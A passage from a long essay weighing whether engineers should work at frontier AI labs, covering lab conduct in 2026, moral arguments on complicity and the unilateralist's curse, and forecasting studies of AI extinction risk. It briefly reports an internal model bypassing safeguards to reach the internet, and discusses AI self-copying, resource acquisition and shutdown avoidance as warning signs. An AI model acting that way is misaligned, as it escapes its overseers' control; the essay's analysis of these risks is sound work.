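China's intentions are also less clear than people usually assume. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and warn that an American rush could provoke it to start. Critics of a ban point to Alibaba, whose chief executive has announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. A company's plan isn't national policy, but it is a reason to doubt that American restraint alone would prevent superintelligence for long.

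Carlsmith makes a similar point about labs. He considers the argument that each developer should act as it wants all developers to act, since all would be better off without a race. He replies that some developers say they will go ahead whatever anyone else does, so they won't follow a good example. This is a reason to support enforced rules, not to think that restraint is impossible.

### What the labs did in 2026

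The labs' conduct gives some evidence about whether they would slow down together. On 12 September, Amodei called for a slower pace in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs had endorsed slower development within nine hours. This makes it harder for any of them to claim that its rivals will race regardless. But the endorsements were not binding, and in Gan's model each lab would gain by breaking a voluntary promise to slow down.

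OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models later that month. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that an internal model had bypassed safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, and that OpenAI said the pause hurt its competitive position. A leading lab can evidently stop for a while without a law or a treaty. But the pause followed an actual security failure, so it is weaker evidence that a lab would stop because of a danger it only expects.

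On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to set up internal safety controls and a team to check that they work, use an external auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI, so Gan predicts that it won't slow the race.

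The accord could still make the race safer if the audits lead companies to do more safety research. In Gan's model, raising safety research from 5 per cent of computing power to 25 per cent lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 54 per cent. The labs respond by racing faster, which offsets some of the benefit. If they also had a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4 per cent. The audits would also help test claims that one lab is more careful than another, but the accord doesn't require the companies to publish the results.

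CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories have since agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of December 2026, and to aim for the board committees to meet by the end of January 2027. Until then, the accord is mostly evidence of what the companies are willing to promise.

Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it would postpone the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no security incident had prompted the delay. The company also introduced an experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model in research on its successors. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from capabilities work to safety and security and that more than 100 other employees would follow, but that smaller research projects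 continued.

This is better evidence of care than a statement of principle, because Anthropic gave up time before anything had gone wrong. It doesn't show how the company would behave if it were about to lose its place at the frontier. The effect is also small. If Anthropic reached the end of the takeoff the full six weeks later and its rivals didn't respond, the chance of catastrophe would fall by about one percentage point on Gan's figures.

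Amodei thinks voluntary steps are not enough and wants federal law to require testing and independent assessors inside the companies. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards required before each further step. Business Standard reports that OpenAI also wants common standards, so that companies that take more time over safety don't lose out to faster competitors.

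A company that defends its work by pointing to careless rivals has good reason to support binding rules on them, including rules that would slow its own research. If it opposes such rules, it helps preserve the situation it uses as an excuse. Before joining, an engineer can check which laws the company has supported and whether they would slow development or only require more tests.

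## Whether taking part can be wrong whatever the result

An engineer might accept that a careful lab makes the race to AGI safer and still refuse to work there because she doesn't want to help build AGI. Adding up the effects of her choice can't justify that refusal, since this method gives a death she helps to cause the same weight as one she fails to prevent. Consequentialists accept this equal weighting because they think the right act is the one with the best results. Utilitarians are consequentialists who measure results by everyone's well-being. Many other philosophers think that how a person brings about the results also matters.

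### George the chemist

The best-known example is in "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), by the philosopher Bernard Williams. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. Poor health limits the jobs he can do, and his wife has to work, which strains the family and harms their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare.

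George opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will still exist if George refuses. The post will then go to another young chemist, who has no scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

For a utilitarian, George should obviously accept the job, since his family gains an income and the weapons research goes more slowly. Williams doubted that this answer was right, and doubted even more that it was obvious. But he didn't think people must always refuse to take part in harm. In his companion case, an army captain is about to shoot 20 innocent prisoners and offers to free 19 if a visitor named Jim shoots the other, and Williams thought Jim probably should.

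Williams objected to the reasoning. Utilitarians hold that George is as responsible for the rival's work, if he could have prevented it, as for his own. *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), a set of course notes from Pomona College, uses the term negative responsibility for this idea. Williams thought that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions. He connected this with integrity, meaning a unity between a person's deepest commitments and their actions. Someone who has built his life around opposing these weapons can't treat that commitment as one preference among many, to drop whenever another person's plans make that useful.

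Consequentialists reply that by refusing, George would put a clean conscience ahead of the lives of people his rival's weapons might kill. Williams answered that critics who call George squeamish add no new consideration and only invite him to see his feelings as a utilitarian would. That answers the charge of squeamishness but not the concern for the possible victims, who have little reason to care whether George honoured his own commitments. Under any plausible morality, people should also set their commitments aside in some emergencies. Williams's argument therefore shows more convincingly that George would lose something by accepting than that he should refuse.

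George's case applies only partly to AI. He thinks the weapons are bad, whereas many AI researchers think their product will be good and give up no commitment by building it. A researcher who has devoted her life to curing disease might even betray that commitment by staying out of AI. Integrity gives people a reason to act on their convictions, but it doesn't show whether those convictions are right. Joe Carlsmith's position is closer to George's, because he joined Anthropic while believing that a wiser world would not yet allow any company to build superintelligence.

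George would also do good by being less productive than his rival. A frontier lab usually offers a job to the best candidate it can find, so a capabilities researcher who accepts will probably speed up the work. To copy George, she would have to work slowly on purpose, deceiving her employer and perhaps losing the job. The older chemist's argument applies better to a safety job, because a less scrupulous replacement might do the work less carefully.

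### Sharing in a harm that would have happened anyway

The older chemist assumes that George can't be doing wrong if the research would go ahead without him. But some philosophers argue that a person can be complicit in a harm, or share responsibility for it, even if they made no difference to whether it happened.

The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit imagined two men who shoot him at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither man shortened Parfit's life, yet it seems absurd that neither did anything wrong. Another of Parfit's examples, which the New Statesman retells, has a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that increases every victim's pain by a thousandth of the full amount, too little for anyone to notice. Once all the torturers have pressed their buttons, every victim is in agony, but each torturer can say that he made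 nobody feel any worse.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit suggested that such acts can be wrong because of what the group does together. He withdrew the suggestion in *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough, unpublished draft, where he argued that each torturer's own act is bad enough to condemn. Each torturer unnoticeably increases the pain of a thousand victims, and those increases add up to as much pain as fully torturing one person. The gunmen, he argued, are to blame for what they had reason to expect. If neither knew about the other, each attempted murder. If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each did wrong by agreeing, because his agreement made it likely that the other would shoot.

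The point about agreement applies to AI companies. A lab that announces it will race whatever happens makes its rivals more likely to race, so it can't use the resulting race as an excuse.

Many everyday harms have a similar structure. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, describes choices that would prevent serious harm if enough people made them, though one person's choice seems to change nothing. In a major consequentialist reply, *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) argues that people in many such cases overlook small probabilities. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens from a factory farm whenever he has sold 25. A customer who buys one has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer, and otherwise changes nothing. On average, the purchase causes one chicken to suffer, just as it would if the butcher replaced each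 bird separately.

In general, suppose *n* people act, their acts together do an amount of good *g* and harm *B*, and one unknown act triggers all the harm. The expected value of each act is then

(g − B) / n,

which is negative whenever the harm exceeds the good.

The calculation has the same form for a researcher whose work ends the takeoff 1.2 hours sooner. If her work does harm in this way, the harm explains what is wrong with it without a theory of complicity.

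Kagan's reply fails when an act has no chance of making a difference, and Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues that there are such cases. The nearest equivalent in AI would be an engineer whose lab would otherwise hire someone to do exactly the same work. If she takes the job, he does nothing else of consequence, so her expected effect on AGI is zero. Anyone who still thinks she does wrong has to appeal to something like complicity. Nefsky warns that switching to another moral theory, such as Kant's, doesn't avoid the difficulty, because we would still have to explain why a superfluous act matters.

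Perfect substitutes are rare, so complicity will seldom decide whether someone should take a job. It matters more for blame. Like the gunmen, an engineer who expected her work to cause a disaster can't escape blame by saying that someone else would have done the work.

Dividing the credit or blame equally doesn't tell people what to do either. In an example Kagan uses, five people together save 25 lives when four would have been enough. Equal division credits each of them with five lives, so the fifth person would seem right to join in rather than rescue someone drowning nearby. But joining in saves no additional lives, and the person nearby drowns.

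### Choosing for everyone who thinks alike

Carlsmith thinks an employee can do good at a company that does harm, but he treats this as an exception. He thinks that, as a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever their institution is doing, so someone who joins a harmful company should expect to do harm. He advises allowing for bias before relying on the exception.

Carlsmith also recognises that joining could do good on balance and still be wrong. His answer relies mostly on his strong intuition that some people he knows are right to work at AI companies. That answer is candid but weak, because he was about to take such a job himself.

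One argument for staying out is that people who reason alike will choose alike. Suppose the heads of two labs think in exactly the same way and have the same evidence. They will make the same decision, even if they never communicate. Each should then compare a world where both race with a world where both hold back, and the second is better. Some philosophers think a rational person should take such correlations into account even when her choice doesn't influence the other person's. On this view, a lab should follow the policy it wants every lab to follow.

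Carlsmith's reply about developers who will go ahead regardless applies here too, because their decisions don't vary with a cautious lab's. He considers whether a lab should instead follow the policy those developers would adopt if they had better values, but finds this less natural. Parfit similarly says that asking "What if everyone did that?" can be disastrous for someone who ignores what other people will actually do.

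This is a good reply to the claim that one lab's restraint determines what all labs will do. But an engineer's choice may be correlated with other engineers' choices, because people who worry about AI often read the same arguments and apply for the same jobs. If her reasons for refusing a capabilities job also persuade the runner-up, the lab loses both of them, and she was harder to replace than she seemed. If 50 such people would each make the takeoff end 1.2 hours sooner by taking these jobs, it would end about two and a half days later if they all refused.

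If harm and benefit both grow in proportion to the number of people who make the same choice, correlation between their choices raises the stakes without changing which choice is better. It can change the verdict when the effects are not proportional. Fifty refusals, for example, might force a lab to postpone a project that it would continue after one. For safety researchers, the danger may be that too many join. Carlsmith worries that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent, and admits that he is adding to the problem. He thinks this concentration could encourage groupthink and make people reluctant to criticise the company.

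### Imposing a risk on people who were not asked

Häggström's demand for informed consent is also an objection to taking part. Carlsmith accepts a version of it, since he thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. Several employees of leading labs signed the letter, but Carlsmith had not, because he wanted to work out what kind of public support an otherwise safe technology should need.

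People impose small risks on one another without asking, as drivers do on pedestrians. This can be defended because pedestrians also benefit from cars, the law limits how dangerously people may drive, and injured people can claim compensation. The risk from AGI is much harder to defend in this way, because a few companies largely set their own limits and human extinction would leave nobody to compensate.

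One response is to consider what people would agree to if asked. In the illustration with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, the researcher brings AGI 1.2 hours closer. Hardly anyone would agree to that, because it gives each living person an extra 1 in 29,000 chance of dying in a catastrophe and only about a 1 in 3.6 million chance of being saved by an earlier cure.

If the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent and there is little to gain from waiting, the extra risk is about 1 in 6 million and the chance of rescue about 1 in 930,000. Most people would probably accept those odds, so imagined consent gives much the same answer as adding up lives. Actual consent is a further requirement, but no engineer can obtain it from eight billion people. The nearest practical substitute is a decision by governments accountable to them.

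The same objection applies to delaying AGI. If AGI would cure disease, delaying it would leave people to die who never agreed to wait, some of whom would gladly take the risk. The heart patient in Bostrom's comparison can accept a dangerous operation for herself alone. She can't accept the risk of AGI without imposing it on her neighbours, and they can't choose to wait without making her wait too. If everyone had to consent, neither building AGI nor delaying it would be permissible.

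Many people would break the tie by distinguishing between killing and letting die. Researchers whose system destroys humanity have killed people, whereas those who decline to build it have failed to save people from disease. Someone who agrees with Williams that we are specially responsible for what we do will therefore find the objection to building AGI stronger than the objection to not building it. A consequentialist rejects the distinction but must then compare the number of lives at stake on each side, and the lack of consent no longer matters much.

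The mirror-image argument is stronger against a government that bans AGI than against an engineer who turns down a job, because the government forcibly prevents other people from developing the cure, while the engineer doesn't prevent anyone from doing anything.

### When the most optimistic person decides

Asking other people also guards against one person's mistake. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers groups in which everyone wants to do good and anyone can act alone. If members judge the act independently, the person with the most favourable estimate decides for all of them, and that estimate is likely to be too high. The problem gets worse as the group grows, even if nobody is biased.

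Suppose five researchers have each found a method that would bring AGI closer, and each must decide whether to publish. Publication would in fact do harm, with a value of −1. Each researcher's estimate equals the true value plus a random error, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that at least one of *N* people publishes is

P = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ,

where *V* is the true value and F(−V) is the probability that one person correctly judges the act to be harmful. Here that probability is about 84 per cent, so each researcher has only a 16 per cent chance of making the mistake. The chance that all five get it right is 0.84 multiplied by itself five times, or 42 per cent. There is therefore a 58 per cent chance that somebody publishes. On average, the highest of the five estimates is about +0.16, although the true value is −1.

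The same assumptions show how much depends on the way the group decides.

| How the five decide | Chance they publish if the true value is −1 | Chance they publish if the true value is +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can publish alone | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| Anyone can block publication | Under 0.1% | 42% |

The last row shows the reverse of the curse. When anyone can veto a good idea, the most pessimistic person decides, and the group usually misses the benefit. Bostrom and colleagues therefore don't advise caution in every case. Under their principle of conformity, people should become less likely to act alone, or to block others alone, by enough to remove the group's bias. Researchers could talk to each other first, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go.

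They could also demand a larger expected benefit before acting. In one version of the model, where good and bad ideas are equally common, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of four people should act only on an estimate above about 1. For an idea with a true value of −1, this lowers the chance that somebody acts from about 50 per cent to 9 per cent. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a forum post, argues that sensible people will make part of this correction without coordinating, but agrees that a majority vote works far better.

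*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting without society's permission has mostly been beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly favour their principle. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most people with access presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They may be right, but past mistakes were also mostly survivable, so the record is weak evidence about a decision that could kill everyone.

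The unilateralist's curse fits some AI decisions better than others. One researcher can publish a secret and one lab can release a dangerous model, so the most optimistic judgement may decide whether these things happen. The curse fits the decision to take a job less well, because one person joining a lab does not by itself launch AGI. Hiring does produce a related bias, however, because the people who join a lab are mostly those who judged its work worthwhile. Even if joining changed nobody's mind, the staff would be more optimistic on average than equally informed outsiders.

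A vote among the labs would have the same defect. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people can't take an action only because they once judged it bad and so never developed the means. Leaving them out of a vote favours those who went ahead. A vote among the labs would exclude everyone who declined to build a frontier lab because they thought it too dangerous.

### Why Rotblat left the Manhattan Project

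One of Bostrom and colleagues' examples is Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium might produce a chain reaction and an enormously powerful explosion. He told nobody at first, though he guessed correctly that other scientists could make the same discovery. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in his colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, that disclosure set off Britain's bomb project.

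In *leaving manhatten project*, Miller (2005) quotes Rotblat's later explanation of his motives. Rotblat had convinced himself that only the threat of retaliation could stop Germany from using a bomb, and he never intended the Allies to use theirs, even against the Germans. He went on to work at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the bomb.

In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat describes what changed his mind. At a dinner in March 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. The Soviets were then America's allies, and thousands of them were dying every day fighting Germany. The physicist Niels Bohr also told Rotblat that he feared a nuclear arms race between East and West.

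In an interview reproduced in *Joseph Rotblat*, Rotblat said he had at first stayed on the Manhattan Project, unhappily, because the Germans might still find a shortcut. Late in 1944 he learned that they had abandoned their own project, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In the obituary *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail.

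Rotblat had joined because someone worse might build the bomb first, and he left when that reason no longer applied. His departure sometimes inspires people who think that taking part in dangerous research is simply wrong, though that wasn't his reasoning. Leaving didn't stop the bomb, so if only immediate effects counted, it would be hard to see what he achieved. But Rotblat cared about what his own work was for, which is closer to Williams's idea of integrity. He turned to medical physics, and then spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons, for which he shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

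Many of his colleagues had also joined because of Germany, and he asked several of them why they stayed. Most often they were curious to see whether the bomb would work, and thought the debate about its use could wait until after the test. Others wanted to delay that debate until the war with Japan was over, because they believed the bomb would save American lives. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers.

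AI researchers face similar temptations, with more money involved. Carlsmith notes that employees who own shares in an AI company can lose a lot of money when the company chooses safety over commercial success. He decided to accept shares in Anthropic for the time being, while arranging his finances so that he could afford to leave.

Knowing when to leave is also harder in AI. Rotblat's reason for staying depended on one country's project, and it disappeared when that project ended. A lab that fears careless rivals will probably always be able to name another one. An engineer who joins for that reason therefore needs a more definite condition for leaving, such as the lab refusing to support binding rules on everyone. Even if she sets that condition in advance, she may not act on it. Forty years after he left Los Alamos, Rotblat wrote that he couldn't be sure he would behave differently if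 a similar situation arose.

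## Whether evidence can settle the disagreement

An engineer who sets conditions for leaving a lab needs to know what evidence could show that they have been met. Some premises in this dispute will be clearly tested within a few years, others only when it is too late to change course, and some never.

### Four kinds of disagreement

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk on the Lex Fridman Podcast, sorts the premises of "doomers" and "boomers" into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Sorting premises by what could settle them is more useful to someone deciding about a job.

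| Kind of disagreement | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact that will resolve soon | Whether AI can replace a lab's researchers by 2028 | Waiting, or a better test |
| A fact that will resolve too late | Whether superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone | Building it |
| Where the burden of proof lies | Whether labs must show that AGI is safe, or critics that it is dangerous | Agreement on how to decide under uncertainty |
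| A difference of value | Whether people who may never exist count | No observation, though arguments may change minds |

Evidence will soon settle several questions that matter to an engineer. Forecasts of when AI will take over AI research start at 2027, and by 2030 everyone will know whether the earliest were right. Chen and colleagues did not check whether their agents' repairs to faulty models survive extensive further training, but another team could. Such experiments would help estimate the value of a month, which depends heavily on how much safety research achieves.

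Predictions of extinction are harder to test. The psychologist Philip Tetlock held forecasters accountable by tying each prediction to an objective measure and a deadline, then waiting. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that this method is unsatisfactory for a prediction that everyone will die, since nobody would be left to check it. Survival wouldn't settle much either. Someone who gives a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2100 also gives an 80 per cent chance of avoiding it, so reaching 2100 safely would be strong evidence only against forecasts that disaster was nearly certain.

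Evidence may never settle disputes about counterfactual effects, because nobody can observe what would have happened if an engineer had not worked on AI. Paul Christiano and his critic both saw what followed the release of ChatGPT but still disagreed about how much the release had brought AGI forward.

### Who has to prove what

When people can't establish the facts, they fall back on a view about who has the burden of proof. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put it on those who want governments to restrict AI. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2026 reissue of a 2024 essay, they consider whether any method could justify an estimate of extinction risk. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from records of similar drivers, but no past events resemble extinction by AI closely enough. Astronomers can use physics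 to estimate the risk from asteroids, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think a government shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

This is a good argument against treating a 10 per cent estimate as a measurement. But it doesn't show that the risk is low, and developers who want to assure the public that it is acceptable have no better method. Anyone who agrees with Olle Häggström that people must consent to such a risk will put the burden on the developers. Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their argument to public policy and accept that forecasts may help private decision-makers. An engineer who turns down a job restricts nobody else's freedom, so she can act on a rough guess that would be a poor basis for a law.

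The two sides also disagree about which outcome needs explaining. One reader of a Forecasting Research Institute post about AI risk suggested that sceptics can point to history, since no technology has wiped out humanity, while worried people have to explain why the future will be different. Another replied that this may be why worried people rely on long arguments, but that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong. Worried people think survival is the outcome that needs explaining, because they believe it requires many things to go right. Five independent steps, each with an even chance, have about a 3 per cent chance of all happening, so the probability of disaster is about 3 per cent if disaster needs all five and 97 per cent if survival does.

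### Why sharing evidence may not be enough

In 1976, the mathematician and economist Robert Aumann proved a theorem that seems to rule out lasting disagreement between reasonable people. It concerns two rational people with the same priors, the probabilities they start from before learning anything that bears on the question. Even if they then learn different things, their updated probabilities for an event must be equal if those probabilities are common knowledge (each knows both figures, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end).

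The proof is short. Let *A* be the event in question, such as a catastrophe caused by AI, and let *M* be everything that is common knowledge between the two people. *M* covers various situations that the first person can tell apart. Her probability for *A* must be the same figure, q₁, in every one of them, or else q₁ would not be common knowledge. Averaging over those situations gives

P(A | M) = q₁.

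The same reasoning applied to the second person gives P(A | M) = q₂. Both people start from the same prior P, so P(A | M) is the same for both, and q₁ = q₂.

With different priors, the left-hand sides are different quantities and need not be equal. Bostrom and colleagues identify the assumption of identical priors as the doubtful one when people apply the theorem to real disputes. They add that making everyone's honest estimate common knowledge can also be hard.

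People in the dispute over AI have different priors. Some start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and others from the fact that many large mammals went extinct on most continents after humans arrived. Both observations are true, but neither establishes how much weight it should get. Two people can therefore share all their evidence, make no mistakes and still disagree.

### Eight weeks of argument

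In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested how far argument could bring together people who disagreed about the risk from AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The researchers recruited 11 people who were sceptical about the risk and 11 who were concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions, and the other two were experts in the field. The concerned participants were all experts, recruited through the effective altruism community and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

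For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
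| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI beats humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force deciding the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The gap at the end was still about 20 percentage points, and much of the small change in estimates had little to do with the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice after the release of GPT-4.

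Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, said in an interview that he saw no sign that 1,000 hours, rather than 80, would have produced agreement (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). Such stubbornness is also common among academics. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations on other subjects, found that about 34 per cent reported changing their beliefs, 24 per cent reported no change and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

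The gap between the groups' estimates is wide enough to reverse the verdict on hastening AGI. If all the risk fell within a takeoff like Gan's and the hazard were scaled to match the 20 per cent estimate, a month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by about 1.3 per cent. That is 20 times the reduction needed to offset deaths from ordinary causes during that month. If the hazard were scaled to the 0.12 per cent estimate instead, the delay would lower it by about 0.007 per cent, roughly a tenth of the reduction needed.

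### The search for a crux

The participants also looked for events that would change their minds by 2030. One of the best they found was a report by METR, or a similar group, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would close the gap by only about 1.2 percentage points in expectation, from 22.7 to 21.5. (These figures are for the median pair of opponents.)

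The sceptics' answers show why the expected change is so small. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics gave such a finding about a 1 per cent chance and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent. For their expected estimate to stay at 0.1 per cent, it must fall to about 0.09 per cent without such a finding. They were therefore almost certain that their estimate would still be close to 0.1 per cent in 2030.

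Large disagreements are hard to close in this way for a more general reason. Someone who expects a piece of evidence to raise her estimate on average should have raised it already. In one of Rosenberg and colleagues' illustrations, a concerned participant starts at 25 per cent and gives a certain event a 20 per cent chance. If it happens, her estimate drops to 6.2 per cent, and if it doesn't, it rises to 29.7 per cent. The small rise is more likely than the large fall, but the average of the two estimates, weighted by their chances, is the 25 per cent she started with.

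The groups also had different cruxes. The concerned participants wanted to know about progress in alignment research and whether major powers would go to war, which could set off a rush to invest in AI. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and AI caught seeking power in harmful ways. AI's effect on the economy in the next few years, though often debated in public, wasn't a strong crux for either group.

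The evidence could still help people agree on what to do, even if it is expected to change the gap between their probabilities only slightly. If METR did report those abilities and the sceptics moved to 1 per cent, the two groups would still be far apart. But a month's delay breaks even at roughly 1 per cent in Gan's scenario, so some sceptics would have reason to stop favouring speed. One of them already called a 1 per cent risk high, and another thought governments should respond to it just as they would to a 25 per cent risk.

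### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups' estimates were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in average well-being below four out of ten. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause at least one of these, and the concerned group gave 40 per cent.

Part of this agreement comes from the longer list of harms, and a forecast for the year 3000 is little more than a guess. Still, the agreement suggests that many sceptics doubt that the danger is close more than they doubt that it exists. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to different expectations about how soon AI will far surpass humans in every relevant field, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how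 well society will respond. They also found an underlying difference in method. The concerned participants gave weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics distrusted such arguments and wanted demonstrations.

The study involved only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show how typical researchers would respond to argument. Other people might also find better cruxes. Still, the study is strong evidence that a few more weeks of careful discussion wouldn't resolve the dispute.

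### Whether good forecasters deserve more trust

If argument can't settle the disagreement, a natural alternative is to trust whoever has predicted AI best so far. The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, gives some idea of who that is. In the tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts forecast the answers to 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of them were known.

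Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the best and worst groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But both groups badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the outcomes that occurred.

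| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better here, though they too thought each of these results was less likely than not. But both groups expected cheaper green hydrogen and much more capture of carbon dioxide from the air than the world achieved, so their errors don't simply show that forecasters underrate technology.

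The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views of the long-term risks, so the accuracy results give little reason to put more trust in the experts' higher estimates of AI risk.

The adversarial collaboration suggests one reason why accuracy about capability may not carry over to risk. If only powerful AI could cause a catastrophe,

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI) × P(catastrophe, given powerful AI).

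The sceptics and the concerned participants nearly agreed on the first factor, at 90 and 88 per cent. Dividing their medians puts the second at roughly 0.13 per cent for the sceptics and 23 per cent for the concerned. A sceptic who became certain that powerful AI was coming would therefore raise the total only from 0.12 to 0.13 per cent. Test scores in mathematics are weak evidence about what goals a powerful AI would have or whether people could control it.

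Estimates of the risk do depend somewhat on how fast AI progresses. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 2 per cent chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and 10 per cent if it is rapid. Someone who learns that progress is faster than expected should therefore worry more. But even a fivefold increase would raise the estimate of the sceptics in the earlier study to only 0.6 per cent.

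The tournament's scoring also has a weakness for this purpose. Individual forecasters scored worse than a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. A person who always predicts that nothing dramatic will happen scores well until something dramatic does. The next large group of answers is due in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1 per cent chance and the experts 9 per cent.

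### Whether the unworried are uninformed

Another explanation for the disagreement is that many AI experts have never studied the arguments about safety. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people, mostly academics in machine learning. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence (the tendency to gather resources and resist shutdown) or knew only the name.

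People who knew such terms were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

But the link is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. The strongest correlation between familiarity and any of the main beliefs about risk was −0.30, which accounts for 9 per cent of the variation. About one in ten of the people Field invited took part, and those already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

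Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that learning the concepts makes people worry. People who already worry have more reason to read about safety, and those who find the subject unconvincing soon stop reading. Similarly, someone who knows the vocabulary of astrology is probably more likely than average to believe in it. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning, so a sceptic could use the same reasoning to argue that knowing less makes people worry.

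Field's survey included a better test, in which each respondent read one of four short texts chosen at random. Three warned about advanced technology and one was an ordinary news article about AI. Respondents' opinions hardly changed, whichever text they read. Five minutes of reading is little exposure, but the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent 80 hours on the subject and also hardly changed their views. Although ignorance may explain why some experts have never considered the danger, it doesn't explain why people who have studied it closely still disagree.

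### What the incidents of 2026 should change

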